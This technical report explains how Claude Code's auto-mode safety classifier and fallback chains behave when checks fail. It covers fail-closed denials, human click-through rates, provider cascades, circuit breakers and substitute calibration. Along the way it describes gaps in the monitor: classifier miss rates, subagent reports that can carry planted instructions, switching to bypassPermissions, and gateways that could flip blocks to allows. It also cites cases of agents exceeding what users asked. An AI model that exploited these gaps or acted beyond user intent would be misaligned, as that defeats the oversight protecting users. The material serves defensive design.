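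Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order and stops at the first step that applies:

1. **The user's rules.** A rule can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. **Reads and local edits.** Claude Code approves most reads, and most edits to files in the project's folder, without asking anyone.
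3. **The classifier.** It reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

If the verdict is block, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead.

This order also limits the damage from an outage. Reads, searches and local edits need no verdict, so they keep working when the classifier fails, as the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Error reference* notes. The agent can still write code, and it can run the tests if the developer has written a narrow rule for that command, but it can't deploy anything.

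Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. A fast filter answers with a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning at length before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

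### What happens when the classifier fails

Claude Code can get its verdicts by sending separate requests to a classifier model, or it can have the server check each action as part of the request that produces it. With the second method, a complete outage at the provider leaves nothing to check, because the main model can't propose any actions. A fault in the check alone is harder to handle, because the main model can still propose them.

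| Failure | What Claude Code does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The server doesn't review the session | Sends its own classifier requests | A notice about charges, if the account pays for those requests |
| The provider doesn't offer the default classifier model, or the organisation's policy excludes it | Uses the session's own model, or an Opus model if the session runs on Fable | The model's name, in the debug log |
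| The server gives no verdict on an action | Denies the action, and can stop the turn after ten such responses in a row | A dim "Not run" line, then a warning that Claude has stopped |
| A classifier request fails, for example through overload | Doesn't run the action; Claude usually tries again | A dim "Not run" line, with the cause in the full message if known |
| The classifier's response is unreadable | Blocks the action | A line beneath the action, but no notification |
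| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | Blocks the action and tells Claude to continue with other tasks | A line beneath the action, but no notification |
| The conversation is too long for a classifier request, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user, if there is one | A permission prompt |
| The classifier can't review a subagent's finished work | Delivers the report | A note on the report to verify the work |

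If a response arrives complete but without review results, Claude Code treats this as a sign that the server isn't reviewing the session, which can happen when a gateway between Claude Code and the server removes the request for a review. If the response breaks off before the results arrive, or Claude Code can't read them, it treats the review as failed, records no verdict and denies the action. It doesn't count missing results as a pass in either case, whereas an Azure client that ignores the error marker does.

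Claude Code uses the replacement model when the default, Claude Sonnet 5, is unavailable long-term, such as when a provider doesn't sell it. For a temporary outage, the documentation describes only denying the action. According to the documentation, if a developer's Amazon Bedrock account lacks permission to use the classifier model, every classifier request fails, and Claude Code can't run any action that needs the classifier until somebody grants the permission.

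When the session's own model replaces the usual classifier model, it reviews actions it proposed itself, so it may repeat its own mistakes. The design reduces this risk a little, because the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations for them. The published error rates are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may not hold for a replacement.

A subagent is a separate agent that Claude gives part of a task to. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, most of the subagent's riskier actions as it works, and the finished work at the end. If the classifier is down for the final review, Claude Code fails open, delivering the subagent's report with a note added. This is defensible because the subagent's actions have already gone through the normal checks, and withholding the report wouldn't undo them.

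But the note is only advice to the main model, and in the record-counting experiment with silent faults, warnings helped two of the three GPT-5.6 models very little. The subagent's report could also pass on malicious instructions that someone planted in a file it read. The most likely harm is a bad edit to the project's own files, because the main agent can make those edits without a verdict, while its next shell command would still need one.

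When Claude Code sends part of the conversation to the classifier, a safety filter on Anthropic's servers may refuse the request because of something said earlier, even if the new action is harmless. Retrying doesn't help, because the same text triggers the filter again. Before version 2.1.225, Claude received the same message as for a genuine block, and the refusal counted towards the three blocks that pause auto mode. Claude Code now tells Claude that the action has not been judged unsafe, so Claude has no reason to look for a "safer" version of a harmless command.

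### Retries, messages and the limit of ten

After most temporary failures, such as overloaded servers, timeouts and dropped connections, Claude Code retries up to ten times, waiting longer each time, according to Anthropic's error reference. It doesn't retry when the security certificate is invalid, because the next attempt would usually fail too. It also doesn't resend a request if the connection drops after Claude has completed a tool call, since that could run the same command twice.

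If a classifier request still fails, the message names the model and, where possible, the cause: a rate limit, overload, server error, timeout or failed connection. Claude receives the same message and usually tries again after a few seconds.

Anthropic's *错误参考*, the Chinese version of the error reference, lists the wording for server-side checks. For example, a single denial comes with a message that the classifier "gave no verdict (timed out)". Claude Code sometimes delays the denial so that Claude doesn't immediately repeat the action, and it shows the user a countdown during the delay.

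After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code stops Claude's work on the user's latest message. The user can restart the count by sending another message. A run without a user, such as a scheduled script, ends with an error. A subagent stops and returns whatever it has produced.

Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied these actions immediately and never stopped the turn, so Claude could keep proposing actions that could not run, using another model response each time. With the limit, the user will also notice a series of denials that would otherwise be quiet. The documentation gives this limit only for server-side checks, so a session that sends its own classifier requests may keep failing for longer.

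In runs without a user, Claude Code handles genuine blocks in the opposite way from failed checks. The engineering account describes ending the process after three blocks in a row, but in the November documentation, Claude keeps working. Treating blocks and failed checks differently makes sense because Claude can often find another way to do the task after a genuine block, whereas a failed check stops every approach that needs a verdict.

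Anthropic's configuration guide explains how to tell a genuine block from a missing verdict on screen. The message for a genuine block includes the classifier's name and usually the rule it applied, such as "Production Deploy". A missing verdict appears as the dim line "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer", or as a message about the classifier itself. Until version 2.1.296, a failed classifier request appeared as a red error.

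The dim line suits a fault that clears in seconds, but it is easy to overlook when the fault lasts. Claude Code also leaves refused requests and unreadable responses out of its list of denied actions. A developer who checks only that list could find it empty and conclude that the classifier had approved everything.

Published user reports of classifier outages seem to be scarce. The nearest documented case is an old fault described in the error reference. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and auto mode denied every action it checked until the token was renewed. Claude Code now renews the token and retries once. The hospital's expired access key was the same kind of fault, but it would have left the assistant running unchecked all weekend.

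### The study of 1,053 testers

Claude Code could ask the user instead of denying the action, as Manual mode already does for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how well people review such requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran regardless of the tester's answer.

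The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
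| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People clicking through prompts would have added almost nothing to a working classifier.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers in each group.

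There are good reasons to treat the size of the gap with caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing to lose from a mistake, whereas a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases, catching 83%. The comparison included no harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of wrong blocks in the earlier test suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but it comes from different data.

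Anthropic adds that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but the controlled study is better evidence that people don't read the prompts closely. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them.

A comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because developers chose the mode themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand whenever he works on production infrastructure. If many developers do the same, manual sessions contain riskier work, which would explain some of the difference.

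### Handing the decision to a person

Suppose the classifier is down and Claude Code asks the developer to approve every action instead. If she behaves like the testers, she approves more than 86% of the dangerous actions. The log then contains a human approval for each of these, which makes the protection look better than it is.

The workload makes this worse. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a similar system. Vorwerck reports that a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack. The engineer now often runs three or four sessions at once.

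Suppose four sessions together propose 120 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one properly. Normally, 12 of those actions reach the person, and reviewing them takes six minutes. If the small model fails and all 120 go to the person, reviewing them takes the whole hour. After 25 minutes the reviewer has answered 50 prompts, and beyond 50 prompts the testers caught only about 5%.

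People may do better when they get few questions and know why they are getting them, though the study didn't test this. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which gives some reason for hope. The 39% suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't measure how well they detect harm, since they often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it's dangerous.

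During an outage, Claude Code could therefore collect the pending actions into one plan, with the irreversible ones at the top, and ask the user to approve it. It should also tell the user that the classifier hasn't reviewed these actions, because a developer used to auto mode may assume that the classifier filtered out the worst ones before she was prompted.

The fallback after three genuine blocks has a similar weakness, because a user's approval is weak evidence that the action is safe. Testers blocked only 137 (about 15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. A user who has just seen three blocks may be more alert than the testers were, and Claude Code still needs some way to correct the classifier's mistakes.

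### The price of stopping

Failing closed does the most harm when nobody is watching the agent. One of Nuro's engineers started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three proposed code changes. If the server-side check had failed at 11 p.m., ten responses without a verdict would have ended the turn. Even if the fault lasted only a few minutes, the agent would have lost the remaining six hours of work because nobody was awake to send another message. For a run like this, a program that restarts the work every half hour would be better than stopping for good.

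Developers can also respond to repeated denials by turning the check off with Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, which runs almost everything without a prompt or a classifier. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents auto mode as a safer alternative for developers who were already skipping the checks. In figures Anthropic published in August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode.

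Anthropic gives no figures for how many developers switch to `bypassPermissions` during an outage, but a small share could cancel the benefit of failing closed. Suppose the classifier is down for one hour. If Claude Code failed open, every developer would have one hour without a check. If it fails closed and a share *s* of developers switch for an eight-hour working day, the average is 8*s* unchecked hours per developer, which is worse than failing open if *s* is more than one in eight. If those developers forget to switch back for a 40-hour week, the threshold falls to one in 40.

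Claude Code makes the switch slightly inconvenient. The mode appears as an option only if the developer enabled it at the start of the session, so most would have to restart. That helps, but a developer who does restart has a new session with no check and gets no reminder when the classifier recovers. An exception that expired after 15 minutes, or as soon as the classifier worked again, would remove most of the extra exposure.

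The hospital could impose the same limit on its own staff. If an engineer can turn off the output check at night to get the assistant working again, the check should turn back on automatically.

### Choosing the last step

An application can try several providers in turn. If they all fail, it has four main options for handling the action or reply. The table compares these options for 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. It uses the classifier's 89% catch rate and 0.4% rate of wrong blocks, and the testers' 13.6%. The 30% for a pattern check is the same assumption as in the hospital's six-hour outage.

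| Last step | Dangerous actions that run | Effect on the 990 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| (Classifier working) | About 1 | About 4 blocked |
| Denial | 0 | All blocked |
| Decision by a person who clicks through | About 9 | Nearly all run, after a short delay |
| Queue until the classifier recovers | About 1 | All delayed, about 4 then blocked |
| Pattern check that runs anything it doesn't match | 7 | Nearly all run at once |

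Even the weak pattern check does better here than the human reviewer. The ranking would reverse if the patterns caught less than 13.6%, or if the reviewer were careful and had time.

Denial is the right default for anything irreversible, and it is much less disruptive when some actions are permitted in advance, like the robots' emergency actions in *AuthGuard-R*. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode works this way: it runs reads and whatever the user's rules have approved, and denies everything else that would need a prompt. Even a short list of permitted actions can keep most of a coding session going.

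A list of forbidden patterns is less reliable than a list of permitted ones because it can miss a command written in an unexpected form. Anthropic warns, for example, that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same from another folder. With a permitted list, Claude Code denies a command in an unexpected form instead of running it.

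Claude Code's fast first-stage filter is stricter than the full classifier. It misses fewer harmful actions but blocks far more harmless ones. If the second stage were too slow during an overload, the filter could serve alone as the last fallback, though it would block about 8.5% of harmless actions. This wouldn't help in a complete outage, because both stages run on the same model.

A queue gives the best protection if the work can wait. Agents often need the result of one command before they can choose the next, so a single queued action may hold up everything after it. A queued action can also become unsafe while it waits. A command to delete a folder may be harmless at 9 p.m. but destructive at midnight if a colleague has saved something there in the meantime. The check should therefore run just before the action, on the exact version that will run. If a user's own script changes an action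 after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the changed action because the verdict applies to the old version.

The options work best in combination:

```
function last_step(action):
    if action matches a forbidden pattern:
        return DENY
    if action is on the permitted list:
        return RUN
    if action can wait:
        return QUEUE
    if a qualified person has time to review it:
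        return ASK
    return DENY
```

The person comes late in this order because a person's attention is limited. The lists and the queue handle most actions first, leaving only the few urgent ones that no rule covers. If nobody is available, or too many actions arrive at once, the function returns a denial.

The hospital assistant's permitted list is its stored set of approved leaflets and standard answers. A question about when to reorder tablets can wait in the queue until the outside model is working again. A pharmacist can't review the rest, because checking 1,000 replies an hour at one minute each would take 17 pharmacists, and a six-hour outage would leave a backlog of 100 hours of work.

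The pharmacist on duty could, however, help the few patients who can't wait. Because the model has failed, the application can't use it to identify them, but it can show every patient a button marked "I need an answer now". A patient who presses it gets the pharmacist's telephone number and the emergency number, which the application can show without a verdict.

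## The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026: building a cascade of providers

An operator can avoid some last-step decisions by asking a second provider when the first fails, and then a third. Such a provider cascade works only if at least one provider is up. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok, still called xAI in many reports) all had outages.

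### What failed that morning

IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduce the status updates from Anthropic and OpenAI. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the cause each company gave.

| Company | Began (UTC) | Ended | What failed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
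| Anthropic | 13:26 (first notice) | 16:16 | Claude's apps and API, for the Mythos and Fable models and Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | 13:30 | 17:07 | Grok's apps and its APIs in the eastern and western US | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI | 14:43 | 16:55 | ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three had problems at once for 93 minutes. This matches the time from OpenAI's first errors to Anthropic's recovery, but it may be too long. Xinhua reports that OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 15:17 and later had a second period of errors. If ChatGPT worked normally between the two periods of errors, the overlap was shorter, but at least 34 minutes.

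A hospital with all three companies in its cascade might still have received verdicts. OpenAI's notice mentions only ChatGPT and Codex. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* counts 15 affected components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, but none of the API that other applications call. Anthropic called its list of affected models exhaustive, and the list did not include its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, so a check that ran on one of those may also have kept working.

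A smaller model from the same company isn't a dependable backup. techtrenches.dev describes a half-hour incident on 25 October that affected Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 together. A cascade through those three models would have met the same fault at every step.

Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini on 3 September, but Google did not confirm a general outage. According to International Business Times, the status page for Google AI Studio listed a problem with newly created API keys. An operator who signed up for Gemini that morning as an emergency backup could have run into that problem, so it is safer to create and test keys for every provider in advance.

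### Was there a common cause?

SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is an obvious candidate. Çakmak's *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center* (2026) reports that the two companies announced in May that Anthropic would use Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month.

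The timing also fits, since Anthropic's first notice and the recorded start of Grok's outage are four minutes apart. But Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* reports that Grok now runs on Colossus 2 and 3, which are more than ten miles from Colossus 1. A single fault could therefore have caused both outages only if it affected something the sites share, such as a power supply or a network. In the reports from that week, neither company said this had happened.

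The link to OpenAI is weaker. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions a theory from users on X that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can cause an overload without extra users. On 14 July, for example, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and users had errors for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Extra users could have made the September fault worse, but no company published traffic figures that would show whether they did.

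ITPro also looked for a shared supplier. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare said its services were running normally.

The clearest documented dependency is that of the coding tool Cursor, which had errors from 14:17 to 16:31 and attributed them to Anthropic (Pingoru, 2026). A hospital could build the same dependency into its safety check. If its first choice is Claude and its second is a moderation vendor that also uses Claude, a Claude outage could disable both.

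### The cascade as an algorithm

Suppose the fictional hospital has accounts with three providers, A, B and C, and wants a verdict on each draft reply within three seconds:

```
function cascade(question, reply):
    deadline = now + 3.0 seconds
    for provider in [A, B, C]:
        if provider's circuit breaker is open:
            record(provider, "skipped")
            continue
        limit = deadline - now - time reserved for later providers
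        answer = provider.check(question, reply, limit)
        result = classify(answer)
        record(provider, answer.model, result, time taken)
        if result is ALLOW or BLOCK:
            return result
    return NO_VERDICT
```

The function returns ALLOW only if a provider has explicitly allowed the reply. If all three providers fail, it returns NO_VERDICT. The application then takes its last step, which in Claude Code's auto mode would be to deny the action.

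The application has to stop at the first provider that returns a verdict, whether that verdict is allow or block. If it asked the next provider after a block, a harmful reply would have three chances to pass. If each of the three providers independently missed 10% of harmful replies, 27% of those replies would get through.

Patients can also push a message down the list by pasting in a document that is too long for A and B. The verdict then comes from C, which may be the weakest of the three. The hospital can prevent this by splitting long texts into parts that A can process.

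### Reading the failure

The function `classify` decides what a failed call means for the calls that follow:

| Response | Probable cause | What the cascade does |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, dropped connection or server error | Provider down or overloaded | Tries the next provider and counts a failure |
| Status 429 ("too many requests"), with the hospital near its quota | Too much traffic from the hospital | Tries the next provider and pauses calls to this one until the quota resets |
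| Status 429, with the hospital far below its quota | Fault at the provider | Tries the next provider and counts a failure |
| Status 401 or 403 | Expired key or missing permission | Tries the next provider and stops calling this one until somebody fixes the access |
| Message too long or malformed | The message itself | Tries the next provider without counting a failure |
| Empty or unreadable answer | Faulty model or prompt | Tries the next provider and counts a failure |

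The circuit breaker uses the total number of failures to decide when to stop calling a provider, so that total excludes failures caused by the message. Otherwise, one patient with a very long document could switch off provider A for everybody.

The two rows for status 429 come from a real incident. On the evening of 2 June 2026, OpenAI's Codex rejected valid requests with this code for about 50 minutes. OpenAI (2026) attributes this to a configuration change that made an internal service open connections repeatedly until it used up shared capacity. This disrupted a component that supports rate limiting, so Codex treated valid requests as if they were over the limit.

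Programs usually respond to a 429 by waiting and trying the same provider again, which would have kept them calling the one that was failing. techtrenches.dev recommends waiting only if the operator can trace the 429 to its own quota. The hospital can check this by counting its own calls. It sends about 17 a minute, so if its quota is 500 a minute, a 429 is almost certainly the provider's fault.

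The same configuration change also slowed OpenAI's Responses API, which applications use to call its models. A caller with a short time limit would have had repeated timeouts.

### Three seconds for three providers

The hospital divides its three seconds into 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C. The division matters even when nothing is broken, because healthy providers are sometimes slow. Suppose each provider answers 97% of calls within 1.2 seconds, 95% within 1.0 and 90% within 0.8. In an ordinary hour with 1,000 replies, the cascade works like this:

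| Provider | Time limit | Calls received | Verdicts in time | Calls passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 s | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| B | 1.0 s | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 s | 1.5 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

So 30 replies an hour go to B even though A is working, and about one reply every seven hours gets no verdict at all. If the hospital cut A's limit to 0.8 seconds, B would get 100 an hour. An engineer who wanted faster answers could make that change without realising that it gives a different model three times as many decisions.

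The true number of replies left without a verdict is probably higher than one every seven hours, because slow calls aren't independent. A long reply takes every model longer to read, and it also has more room for dangerous advice.

The limits in the pseudocode depend on how much time is left. If A returns an error after 0.1 seconds, B gets 2.1 seconds, because the function reserves only 0.8 for C. The full 1.2 seconds are lost only when A accepts the connection but doesn't answer. In that case, B receives all 1,000 calls an hour, 50 of them go on to C, and five replies an hour end without a verdict.

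B also needs enough quota for its traffic to jump from 30 calls an hour to 1,000, and other customers of A may be moving to B at the same time. Automatic cascades could overload a popular backup provider much faster than people switching apps by hand, though nobody has shown that displaced users overloaded OpenAI on 3 September.

### Retries

A retry sends the request to the same provider again. It helps when a connection drops, because that failure takes only milliseconds and the second attempt often works. After a 1.2-second timeout, the hospital has no time for a retry and should go on to B.

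Retries make more sense for work that can wait, such as the questions in the hospital's outage queue. The usual method is exponential backoff, in which the program doubles the waiting time after each failure: one second, then two, then four. Ten retries cover about 17 minutes. The program should also vary each wait at random, or thousands of clients that failed together will retry at the same moment.

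Without such pauses, retries can prolong an outage. During one incident, successful ChatGPT conversation requests fell by about 35%, and OpenAI found that retries temporarily increased the traffic. Retries can also multiply across layers of software. If the provider's client library, the gateway and the application each make up to three attempts, one reply can take 27 calls. It is best to enable retries in only one layer.

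### Circuit breakers

If A stopped answering for six hours, each of the hospital's 6,000 replies would wait 1.2 seconds for it, two hours in total. A circuit breaker prevents most of this delay. While the breaker is closed, calls go through normally. After too many failures it opens, and the application skips A. After a pause of, say, 30 seconds, the breaker lets one test call through. It closes if that call succeeds and otherwise stays open for another 30 seconds.

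At the hospital, a reply arrives every 3.6 seconds, so during the outage only about one reply in nine would be used to test A and have to wait. The hospital could spare those patients the wait too by testing A with a synthetic probe instead.

A common rule opens the breaker after five failures in a row. A complete outage would trigger it in under half a minute, but if A failed only 20% of the time, it would take about four hours on average to see five in a row. A better rule counts failures over a longer period, for example ten among the last 50 calls. A healthy provider that times out on 3% of calls would almost never reach ten.

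The breaker shouldn't send all traffic back after one successful test. On 23 July 2026, a network fault at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT, the API and requests to check images for harmful content. OpenAI (2026) reports an initial recovery after three and a half hours. The infrastructure provider's automatic defences against traffic floods then caused a second disruption, which lasted until the afternoon. A breaker that sends a tenth of the calls to A at first, then half, would expose fewer replies to such a relapse.

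### Calling several providers at once

The hospital could also send every reply to all three providers at once. A slow or broken provider would then not delay the check, but checking each of the 720,000 monthly replies three times would cost $2,160 instead of $720, assuming 0.1 cents per check. All three companies would also receive every patient's text.

An application that queries several providers at once would need a rule for combining their verdicts. If it uses the first verdict to arrive, most decisions come from the fastest model, which is often the smallest. If a block from any provider is enough, the check catches more harm, but the application has to wait for the slowest provider, and the wrong blocks from all the providers add up.

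Staggered calls are cheaper. The application calls A, and calls B only if A hasn't answered after 0.8 seconds. It keeps waiting for A, so it can still use a late answer. With the figures above, staggering adds 10% to the number of calls, or about $72 a month. If both answer before the deadline and disagree, the application should block the reply.

### Four seconds a year, or two hours

On paper, three providers look extremely safe. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, the share of time when all three are down is

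0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125,

which is about four seconds a year.

Now suppose that 5% of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that disables all three. That is 5% of 44 hours, or about 2.2 hours a year, which is 2,000 times as long. In general, if each of *n* providers is down for a share *u* of the time, and a share *β* of that downtime is common to all, then they are all down for about

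*βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)^*n*.

With three providers, the second term is already negligible. A fourth provider that shares the common cause would save the hospital about three seconds a year and leave the 2.2 hours unchanged. Reducing *β* from 5% to 1% would cut the total to 26 minutes. The hospital should therefore look for shared parts before it pays for another account.

At four seconds a year, 93 minutes of overlap would take about 1,400 years to accumulate. This doesn't prove that the September outages shared a cause, because 0.5% is only an assumption and outages aren't spread evenly over the day. Load is highest during working hours, and engineers make most of their changes then. If all the downtime fell in the busiest quarter of the week, each provider would be down 2% of that time, and the expected overlap between independent outages would rise to about a minute a year. All three outages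 began in the American morning, so the busy hours may have contributed even if nothing else connected them.

### Looking for shared parts

| Shared part | A case | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Memphis, if its outage affected Claude as well as Grok (unconfirmed) | Ask each provider where it runs the model |
| Cloud region | A fault in an AWS region in October 2025, which took down primary and backup systems there together | Choose a backup in another region |
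| Gateway | The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 | Keep a tested route to one provider that bypasses the gateway |
| Credentials | The same release, which could steal every provider key in a gateway's database | Store one provider's key somewhere else |
| Model family | Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Prepare a model from another company |

techtrenches.dev describes the last case. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export directive, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. AWS, which also offered them, withdrew them at Anthropic's request. GitHub's coding assistant got Fable 5 back after nineteen days. A hospital that used Fable 5 through both Anthropic and AWS would have lost both routes on the same day.

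A second host for the same model is still useful against other faults. For example, two of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 never reached Amazon Bedrock. The investment-research company Brightwave can request the same Sonnet model through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. Thoughtworks also suggests another host as a simpler alternative to a different model, which would need its own tests. For the hospital, a sensible order would be the usual model at its usual provider, then the same model on another host in another region, and finally a model from a different company.

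### One gateway with all the keys

A gateway such as LiteLLM can run the cascade for the application, but calls to every provider then pass through it. According to the newsletter techtrenches.dev, attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM on 21 October 2026 to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. It stole credentials, and on gateways with a database it also copied the tables that held the keys for every provider. LiteLLM's own analysis, quoted in the newsletter, says the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", the keys used to call the models.

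The attack exploited ordinary carelessness. Someone had put a master key in a public code repository in May, and nobody revoked it. An owner's GitHub access token had broader permissions than it needed, and LiteLLM had relaxed its release controls the week of the attack to publish more often. It was the second such attack in seven months on a package downloaded 92 million times a month.

If the hospital had installed that version, it would have had to revoke the keys for A, B and C at once, and every check would have failed with status 401 until it had new ones. The cascade would not have helped, even though all three providers were healthy. The hospital would have recovered faster if it had kept C's key outside the gateway and had already tested a direct connection to C. It can also reduce the risk by installing only a specific version that someone has reviewed, instead of the newest one.

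An attacker who controlled a gateway could turn every "block" into "allow", which would be worse than losing the verdicts. techtrenches.dev reports only stolen credentials, but the risk is another reason to send the hospital's synthetic probes along the same path as patients' replies, including the gateway.

### Calibrating a substitute

A substitute model can't simply reuse the first model's settings. The prompt, for example, may not work. If A answers "safe" and the substitute answers "This reply is safe.", the strict rule that accepts only an exact "safe" returns NO_VERDICT every time the substitute is used. The hospital would find out during an outage that its backup never gives a verdict.

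Thresholds don't carry over either. Many checkers return a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.5 from one model can mean something quite different from 0.5 from another. These figures are invented to show the effect:

| Model and threshold | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First model, blocks at 0.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Substitute, blocks at 0.5 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Substitute, blocks at 0.2 | 85% | 1% |

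To set the threshold, the hospital runs the substitute on replies whose correct verdicts it knows. It finds the threshold at which the substitute wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless replies, then measures what share of the harmful ones the substitute catches at that threshold. A thousand harmless replies are about the minimum, since 1% of them is only ten. With 300 harmful replies, a measured catch rate of 85% is accurate to within about four percentage points.

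The hospital's six-hour outage included 120 harmful drafts. The first model would have let 12 of them through, and the pattern check 84. Ignoring the few calls that time out, the substitute lets 48 through with the threshold copied from the first model and 18 with a threshold calibrated for it. That calibration takes an afternoon and stops 30 more harmful drafts, so it prevents more harm in this case than most of the engineering around it.

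Calibration doesn't last, because providers update their models. While the first model still decides, the hospital can also send 5% of ordinary replies to the substitute to see whether the two models are starting to disagree more often. At 0.1 cents per reply, this costs $36 a month. It doesn't test the switch itself. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model to see whether people can finish their work without new permissions or rewritten prompts. The hospital could do this for ten minutes on a quiet morning, with an engineer present.

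### Recording which model answered

The cascade records the model named in the answer, which may differ from the one the application requested. For example, when a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 triggers its safety classifiers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers by default. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents under security restrictions and kept this default, because companies would use Fable 5 that way. Its results for Fable 5 can therefore include work by Opus 4.8.

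Safety flags trigger these switches. Outages don't explain them, because Davidovich and colleagues discarded and repeated any trial in which a provider failed. For a safety check, such a switch could be more serious than an outage because it depends on the content. A reply about lethal doses is more likely to be flagged than one about opening hours. If the provider switched models for only 2% of the hospital's replies, those could be largely the 2% that are harmful, and the check's ability to catch them would depend mainly on the substitute model.

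A successful fallback also doesn't show that the answer is good. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol for passing tasks between models and tests it with 40 simulated communication failures. With fallback, 100% of tasks finished, compared with 35% without it. But the protocol falls back from a structured message format to plain text, not from one provider to another. Its rules require every model to accept plain text, which largely explains the 100%.

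Prakash compared the formats in a separate experiment with real models. Plain text needed 59% more tokens than the structured format, and a judging model rated the quality about the same, at 5.5 and 5.7 out of 10. Switching between safety models could lower quality much more, as the catch rates in the hospital's example suggest, and a completion rate wouldn't show the drop.

Prakash's protocol attaches a record to each result with the model, its version and whether anyone verified the answer. The hospital's record for one reply could look like this:

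```
reply:      48213
A:          timeout after 1.2 s
B:          ALLOW after 0.4 s, score 0.11
model:      (name and version from B's answer)
settings:   prompt 7, threshold 0.2
```

Prakash's record also has a field for the model's confidence in its own answer. In his experiments, unreliable confidence values made the combined answers worse than having no confidence values. The hospital should keep these values for calibration but shouldn't let a substitute model's high confidence override a block.

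With these records, the hospital can raise an alarm on each fallback and repair some of the damage. When A recovers, a program can send it every reply that B or C allowed. After a six-hour outage, that would be about 5,900 checks, at a total cost of about $6. If A's misses are independent of the substitute's, A would flag about 16 of the 18 harmful replies that got through. Similar models tend to miss the same things, so A would probably flag fewer, but a pharmacist could call the patients who received the flagged replies the same morning.

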